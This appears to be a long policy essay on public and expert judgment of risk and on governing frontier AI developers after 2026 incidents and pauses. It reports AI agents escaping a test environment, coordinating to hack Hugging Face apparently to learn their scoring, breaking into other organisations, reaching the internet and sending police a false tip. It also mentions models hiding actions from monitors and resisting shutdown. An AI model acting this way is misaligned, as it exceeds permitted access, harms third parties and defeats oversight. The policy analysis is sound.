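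4. Specialists who compare costs and benefits make fewer of these mistakes.

Sunstein concludes that governments should respect the public's values but leave much of the assessment of risk to specialists. There is good evidence that people give less weight to probability when an outcome provokes strong emotion. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people said they would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18.

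Specialists make mistakes of their own, however, especially about events that have never happened. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about

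0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million,

or a thousand times what they reported. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients. A member of the public who distrusts a very small number may therefore have a point. This is less help to Germany's protesters, because the estimate of 1 in 7,000 comes from actual accidents.

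Sunstein's argument also suggests that the public is sometimes not cautious enough. If people fear what they can remember, they will probably pay too little attention to a catastrophe that has no precedent.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to leaving catastrophes like human extinction to a small community of experts. They argue that researchers who study extinction have to make moral choices, such as how much a future life counts and how much risk to accept for a technological benefit. Everyone would bear the consequences, but the researchers' moral views are not representative. Cremer and Kemp therefore want a wider range of people to take part in these decisions.

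A physicist may know better than anyone whether an experiment has a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth. With six billion people alive, that chance is equivalent to 120 expected deaths, and expertise in physics does not help anyone decide whether the knowledge gained is worth that risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticised the reviews of one such experiment for judging acceptable risk by the personal standards of scientists whom the people in charge had chosen to consult.

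The best reply to Cremer and Kemp is that consulting the public leaves out some of the people at risk. Foreigners and future generations have no vote. Germany's neighbours, for example, breathed some of the extra pollution from its coal plants. Also, people with very different moral views agree that extinction would be terrible, and many disputes are therefore about facts rather than values.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that wider participation would help, at least for AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that many decisions about AI don't need their own democratic approval, and that legislatures and agencies already exist to make the ones that do. He adds that participation takes time and money, which favours people who have plenty of both, and that a public focused on AI may neglect more important problems.

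Himmelreich's objection that public participation duplicates existing institutions is weakest for frontier models, because no American agency has the power to approve or halt one. But a legislature could give an agency that power without asking thousands of citizens to take part in each decision. His argument therefore counts against consulting the public on every model, but not against stricter laws.

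### What citizens decide after studying the question

A citizens' assembly might answer some of the objections on both sides. Organisers select ordinary people, partly at random, to reflect the population, and give them time to question experts and discuss the evidence before they decide. If Sunstein is right that people react to whatever comes to mind, the members' views should change during the discussions.

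South Korea chose well in 2017, when the government asked a citizens' panel whether to finish two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In the initial survey from which organisers drew the panel, 36.6% of people wanted to finish them, 27.6% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. After about a month of study and discussion, 59.5% of the 471 panellists voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to stop. Polls that autumn still showed the wider public closely divided. But 53.2% of the panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, so the panel had not simply been won over to it. The government accepted the result and resumed construction.

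Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops, *GM Nation?*, included open meetings that attracted many committed opponents. The organisers also recruited 77 people with no strong involvement in the issue and gave them two weeks to look into it. Most of their concerns about the crops grew, although they also became more willing to believe that the crops could help poor countries.

Deliberation can therefore make people either more or less cautious than a poll suggests. This is evidence against the idea that the public fears technology only because it is uninformed. The panels may still have judged wrongly, and the choice of experts and briefing papers may have influenced them.

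Companies have sponsored some of the largest exercises on AI. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Majorities in each country accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced another forum with Meta and other companies, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Questions like these can improve a product, but they assume that the company will release it. The Korean panel, by contrast, could vote to abandon a project on which the developer had already spent more than a billion dollars.

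## Who halted AI systems in 2026, and at whose prompting?

South Korea let a citizens' panel decide whether to finish two reactors. The public had no similar choice about AI models in 2026, and there is no public record of a court or regulator ordering OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training or releasing one. Yet both companies halted some of their own work several times. These pauses were restraint, but democratic accountability caused them only if the companies stopped because they expected trouble from legislators, judges or voters.

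### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks escaped their closed test environment and broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, without a person directing the individual steps. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test scored them.

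Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI said on 21 July that its own systems were responsible. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a UN scientific panel's finding that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July.

Other developers then disclosed break-ins by their own models, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. On 30 July Anthropic said that a search of 141,000 test runs had shown Claude hacking three organisations. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Outsiders therefore learned of the danger from a victim, a journalist or the developers, sometimes months after the break-ins.

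### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic made all the decisions in this table themselves.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated reason | What public bodies had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release | The model's skill at cyberattacks | California's SB 53 had taken effect |
| Before 20 July | OpenAI paused access to an internal model built for long tasks | Failures that its earlier tests had missed | Florida had sued OpenAI in June |
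| July and August | OpenAI suspended risky internal runs, paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face incident; a coming model's possible cyber capability | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an investigation but not announced it |
| August | Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Better security and alignment | The same |
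| 20–25 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Two senators had demanded information from OpenAI |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Florida asked a court that day to halt OpenAI's development of new models |
| By 26 October | Anthropic postponed training its next model | A higher standard of safety | The FTC had subpoenaed both companies, and eight more states had sued OpenAI |
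| By 30 November | Anthropic held back general release of some new models | Safeguards needed time to catch up | Democrats had won Congress and promised oversight |

OpenAI explained its summer pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Besides the Hugging Face incident, it cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety policy. The post mentions no legislature, regulator or court. OpenAI also said its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

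On 25 September, OpenAI said it would resume its paused training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*). It resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). For those three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought that training was still paused.

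The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI moved its frontier training offline. But the safety groups METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that they had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified its repairs. Only OpenAI could judge whether it had met the condition it had set for restarting.

Anthropic, by contrast, decided on its latest delay before the midterms of 3 November, though it could have expected the result. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than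 a month" to investors in a stock-market filing on 26 October.

The blog also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check how much the company postponed. Meanwhile, Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The critic still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January.

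### What officials had done by then

When OpenAI paused training in the summer, public bodies had taken little visible action over agents breaking into computers. Florida's lawsuit mostly concerned harm to ChatGPT's users. The FTC had opened its investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, puts the start before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. But the agency did not confirm the investigation until 30 September, and the companies may not have known about it in August, in which case it could not have influenced them then.

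Congress began to act on 9 September, three weeks after OpenAI announced the August pause. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for documents by 1 October (Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). He called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. The charge remains unproven because METR's reviewers hadn't established when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. If it is right, OpenAI continued testing while only insiders knew of the problem.

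AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information for assessing its models. That week, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. In response to the senators' inquiries, OpenAI said it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report.

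OpenAI's September pause came 16 days after Hawley's letter and a few hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Public pressure is therefore a more plausible cause than it was in August. But new legislation wasn't an immediate threat. President Trump said that week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

The pressure became formal on 14 October, when eight states sued OpenAI. Their complaints were mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users but also cited the cybersecurity incidents, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The next day, the FTC was reported to have subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency reportedly wanted testimony from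 both companies' top executives.

FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, the agency can usually only order a company to change its conduct. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it. That gives some reason to doubt his willingness to act.

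The midterms made further inquiries likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on the oversight agenda for the new Congress. House members from both parties formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. None of this could force a company to stop training a model, but starting in January 2027, Democratic committee chairs would be able to subpoena documents.

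### Who inside a company can say no

OpenAI has an internal check that public officials helped to create. A nonprofit controlled the company, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. They let it proceed that October on several conditions:

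- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the commercial company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can require protective measures, up to stopping a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

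The committee's power is stronger than anything in the American frontier AI laws, but private individuals hold it, and the public can't remove them. There is also no good evidence that they used it in 2026. OpenAI's August post does not mention the committee, and according to KTVU, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns from its own researchers. The attorneys general's condition also refers specifically to releases, but most of OpenAI's pauses concerned training and internal use.

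The August post does describe a more ordinary way to stop a run. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt is enough to stop the work, as it was under the drug law that Frances Kelsey used against thalidomide, but the people applying this rule are OpenAI's own employees.

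Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They elect some of its directors, and the trust was designed to let them eventually elect a majority. The trustees can't directly order Anthropic to halt a model, so they have to elect directors who will. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers without their consent.

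Companies also bind themselves through published safety policies, which they can easily rewrite. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Eight months later, Anthropic delayed its next model without making the delay conditional on its rivals doing the same. Its policy was therefore a poor guide to its conduct. This time the company was more cautious than it had promised, but it can become less cautious at will. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the delay and Anthropic's other new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

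OpenAI's policy may have had more legal force. The April 2025 version required the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. If that clause still applied in August, training Astra without those safeguards could have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. This is the most direct way an AI law could have contributed to the pause. But the fine would have been small for OpenAI, and the company could also have changed the policy first.

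Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for claims that somebody controls a frontier system. They ask for a named person who decides, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop the system, which someone must have used or tested. OpenAI's August post gives dates and numbers and describes a real stop, but it doesn't name the person who ordered it.

### The White House accord

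On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that it "sets forth expectations". When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding.

The accord is not accountability by Bovens's definition, because it gives nobody the authority to punish a company that ignores it. It also came too late to explain the pauses of July, August and September. The FTC confirmed its investigation one day after the signing (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The accord and FTC enforcement could work together, because a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC can act against deception.

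The accord might also help the companies avoid stricter rules, as self-regulation did for the European firms that Héritier and Eckert studied. It is too early to know whether the AI companies will keep their promises as those firms did.

### Did the companies restrain themselves?

The best evidence of self-restraint comes from cases where outsiders did not know there was anything to stop. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused access to a model in limited internal use after new kinds of failure, then restored limited access with more monitoring. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos also came before the summer's incidents, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

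The May warnings count against this reading, because OpenAI kept running its agents after engineers had seen unauthorised traffic and stopped them only after the break-in. The engineers may have misunderstood what they saw, but a company determined to be careful would have investigated further.

OpenAI could also have acted out of self-interest rather than conscience or fear of the law. The agents had compromised parts of its own systems as well as Hugging Face's. A company that can't keep its software out of its own network has an obvious reason to shut that software down, regardless of who is president. It also has to keep its customers and staff. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement in favour of slowing down.

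This practical explanation seems the most likely one for the summer pause. Lawsuits and the prospect of new laws may have lengthened it, but OpenAI would almost certainly have stopped some of this work without them.

Outside pressure probably mattered more in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI first stopped the training run in which the problem occurred. By 25 September, a week before Hawley's deadline, it had extended the pause to all training of its most capable models while it was disclosing the incidents on government websites. Stopping the first run was ordinary engineering, but the wider pause may have been partly a response to the public attention. One escape is also a good reason to check every other run.

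Anthropic's latest delay is the hardest to explain. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports Amodei's statement that no specific security incident or concern caused it. Yet the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic shortly before the company disclosed the delay to investors. Engadget reported that same month that Anthropic's models had tried to access government sites and that one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company was also preparing the largest stock-market listing on record, and a serious accident would have been very expensive. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes a real sacrifice to do the right thing and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that outsiders can't easily see.

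Amodei doesn't think self-restraint is enough, and UA.News reports that he believes only a law can ensure that all the companies comply. His own company's delay doesn't slow its competitors, and if a competitor keeps going, the next delay will hurt his company more.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Internal documents would help most, because they could show whether Hawley's letter or the FTC led executives to choose a longer pause than their engineers had planned. The FTC's subpoenas cover some of these documents, and congressional committees could demand more.

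Researchers could also compare incidents that outsiders knew about with those they didn't. For each one, they would record when the company found out, when the public found out, and when the company stopped the work. If companies paused within a week after eight of ten public incidents but only two of ten secret ones of similar severity, that would suggest they were responding to outside pressure. Researchers would need the companies' records to find the secret incidents.

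Comparing companies would also help. Google and Meta disclosed break-ins too, and they are subject to the same FTC oversight and many of the same state laws. If they reacted very differently from OpenAI to similar incidents, the reasons were probably internal. OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again, so there should be more cases to study, including some after the FTC has closed its investigation or Congress has lost interest.

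## What arrangements could bind a frontier AI developer before it deploys?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to halt and resume their work. Legislators and researchers have proposed several ways to give someone else part of that decision. The proposals can be compared by whether an outsider would learn of a danger in time, whether that outsider could refuse to let the company proceed, whether it is independent of the company, and whether the rule covers models that the company uses only internally.

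### A licence to train or release

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before deploying a model, as drug companies do before selling a drug. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an early case for considering this. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that copies spread quickly. They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly by requiring a licence to release a frontier model or even to train one.

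A full system might have several stages. Before a large training run, the company would describe its plans and security measures to an agency, which could refuse permission or set conditions. The agency would see test results during training and decide again before the company used the model internally or sold it.

Later proposals came closer to making approval compulsory. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced model, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new regulator had a process for reviewing models.

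A licence to train does well on all four questions because the company must apply to the agency before the model exists. A licence to release does not restrict the company's internal use of the model. The main objection to both is that researchers have no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. Without one, an agency might reject every application for lack of proof, or rely on the company's own tests and never reject any.

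Frances Kelsey's review of thalidomide suggests a partial answer, since she could withhold approval just by finding the company's evidence inadequate. An agency could also start with what inspectors can check, such as whether a model's test environment has a route to the internet, even though they can't yet establish the model's goals.

### The power to stop a model in an emergency

The most detailed American proposal would let companies work without a licence but let the government stop them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size:

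- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also follow a published safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and send the department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
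- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The federal rules would be stricter than California's in two ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. Companies would also have to report any theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt.

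But under the revenue tests, a company that spent $20 billion building a model and sold nothing would not count as large. It would need no framework, audit or summary of internal risks, even though outsiders would never see its models. The department could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability each year, and a model took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, an equally capable model would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, and the act would not cover it.

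The verifier's standard is also weaker than it sounds, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects a model to bring $500 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so the safeguards would be acceptable. The bill doesn't specify whether it matters that the company would collect much of the benefit while other people bore the risk.

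### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making a full finding, and without warning if the danger left no time for one. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could block the provisional one only on constitutional claims.

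Under this procedure, the government would eventually have to justify the order, as the EPA had to with asbestos, but the company couldn't keep operating while the order was in dispute. If the company disobeyed, the attorney general could get an injunction without having to show irreparable harm. The fine could reach $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years, which an executive would take more seriously than the fine.

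The bill also makes this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That protects companies from improvised orders. It also means that no other federal official could restrict a model on that ground if the Secretary were unwilling to act.

### A kill switch and a ban

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a rival bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on the same day. It would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do it.

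The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. A model hiding its actions from a monitoring system counts as an incident, even if no disaster results, but anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" does not. The bill also applies only to companies that offer the system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which probably excludes a model that nobody outside the company can use.

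Sanders and Casar's bill would restrict AI without requiring an incident first. It would impose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | The law itself |
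| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Congress, then a new regulator |
| Can it stop training? | Yes | It does not mention training | Yes |
| Does it cover purely internal models? | Yes | Probably not | Yes, because it bans development |

Which systems a ban covers depends on how it defines them. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models may qualify. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the bill's announcement, OpenAI's president said the company's new model, Astra, might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In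 The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific criteria in the bill, such as a system's ability to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Regulators could test for that ability more easily than they could test whether a system matches or exceeds human performance.

### Who decides which state law is stricter?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, though California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it is already in force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, quoted in The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027*, pointed out the irony that the bill drew on the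 California and New York laws it would displace.

On 19 November, after the Democrats won Congress, Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast reported, meaning that state laws that protect people more than the federal act would survive. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

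A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and weaker in another. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident would clearly give way to the federal 72-hour deadline. But if a state required audits twice a year and let less qualified auditors do them, someone would have to decide whether that was more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this problem. Comparing the laws duty by duty, instead of as a whole, would make the decision easier.

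In September, Obernolte was hoping the bill would get a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Private verifiers under public supervision

Governments could let private firms do most of the checking. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a version of this called "regulatory markets". The government sets targets, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show they would meet them. Every AI company must hire a licensed regulator. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and lose their licences if their clients miss the government's targets.

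Hadfield and Clark want to bring private money and skill into regulation, which governments do slowly. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. The government is supposed to catch lenient regulators by watching results, but catastrophes are too rare for that to work. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 0.1% chance. Over ten years, the first group has a 90% chance of a clean record and the second a 99% chance. The government would probably see no difference, although the first group was ten times as dangerous. It would have to judge the regulators by near misses, or repeat some of their tests itself.

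A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better incentives for auditors can help. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some plants at random, pay them from a central fund, and recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Random assignment and central payment would be just as easy for AI, but rechecks might work less well because a model's danger is harder to measure reliably than smoke from a chimney.

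Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary certification scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers certified by a government-authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A company that expected few lawsuits would have little reason to join. If the private body was careless, the public would be poorly protected from misuse, and victims could not recover damages from the developer.

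California's SB 813, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, took a similar approach. An early version would have had the attorney general approve private certifying bodies and given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state, set rules on their conflicts of interest and let people report misconduct, but it would not have given auditors any power over a model.

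The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, because very large developers would have to hire a verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records and internal systems, and would have to report at least every six months. It couldn't block deployment itself, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

The bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main reason to be careful is the threat of losing their licences. A verifier keeps its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored, which rewards candour. But the developer still chooses the verifier, which the Gujarat results suggest is a mistake.

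### Evaluators inside the company

A verifier that visits twice a year may miss a dangerous experiment that lasts a week. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI promised to match it. The evaluators would learn of problems earlier than any regulator does now, including problems with internal models. But they would be there at the company's invitation and couldn't stop anything.

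A law could add powers like those of American mine inspectors. Under the federal Mine Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to withdraw workers from the affected area until the danger has passed. The operator can appeal, but must withdraw the workers in the meantime.

A similar law for AI could let an embedded evaluator halt a training run or test for perhaps 72 hours and report directly to a public agency, which would then decide whether to extend the halt. The short time limit would limit the harm from a false alarm. The agency should also appoint and pay the evaluators, because people who depend on a company for their jobs are unlikely to use this power. Even public inspectors may grow close to the people they work beside, so the agency would need to rotate them.

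### Employees who report a danger

Employees often know of a danger before any inspector does, but they can be reluctant to speak, particularly if much of their wealth is in company shares. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after the press reported it.

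American protection for AI whistleblowers is still uneven. California's SB 53 covers only some employees. Broadband Breakfast reports that Utah's failed bill would have given whistleblowers the right to sue. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes protections in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act, as written in July, has none. It would set up a confidential channel for any member of the public, including employees, to report an incident, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who used it.

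Companies object that employees could leak trade secrets or report dangers they have misunderstood. A law can address most of these concerns by protecting good-faith reports to a designated agency rather than every disclosure to the press. The agency can check the facts, but it also needs the power to act, because a whistleblower can only supply information.

Without such protection, employees may leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation drew attention to the risk but did not give regulators any documents to examine.

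### A public record of who decided

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record of decisions that a company could adopt by itself within days. For each important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. A supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that named the decision-maker but not those who objected.

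The record would cover releases as well as earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. The company would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one, so outsiders could see whether checking was falling behind.

On its own, the record only makes a company explain itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this and describe publication as a first step towards a contract, and then a law, that gives an outsider the power to stop a system. They also see a risk that people will avoid justified decisions to protect their reputations, as a surgeon might refuse very sick patients to keep his death rate low. To address this, they propose judging decisions by whether they were reasonable when they were made, not by how they turned out.

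Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have had written statements of what they are responsible for, and regulators can punish them personally. In 2023, regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. The fine was small for a bank executive, but the bank could not claim that nobody in particular was responsible.

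### Rules written by the public

Citizens could also help decide how models should behave. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written "constitution", a set of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that a constitution written by a company lacks legitimacy even if it is sensible. He wants citizens to deliberate on the principles and "AI courts" to decide how they apply in hard cases.

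In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on one another's suggestions. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on the public constitution performed about as well on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. Anthropic chose the method and decided what to do with the result, so the public had only an advisory role.

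More recently, Microsoft opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. One provision of the draft prohibits a model from ever resisting shutdown.

Public rules fail most of the four tests as a way to restrain a developer. They don't reveal dangers or let the public refuse a release. Training a model on a good rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. But an agency that licensed models would need a standard of acceptable behaviour, which a public process could supply.

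### What each design would have done in July 2026

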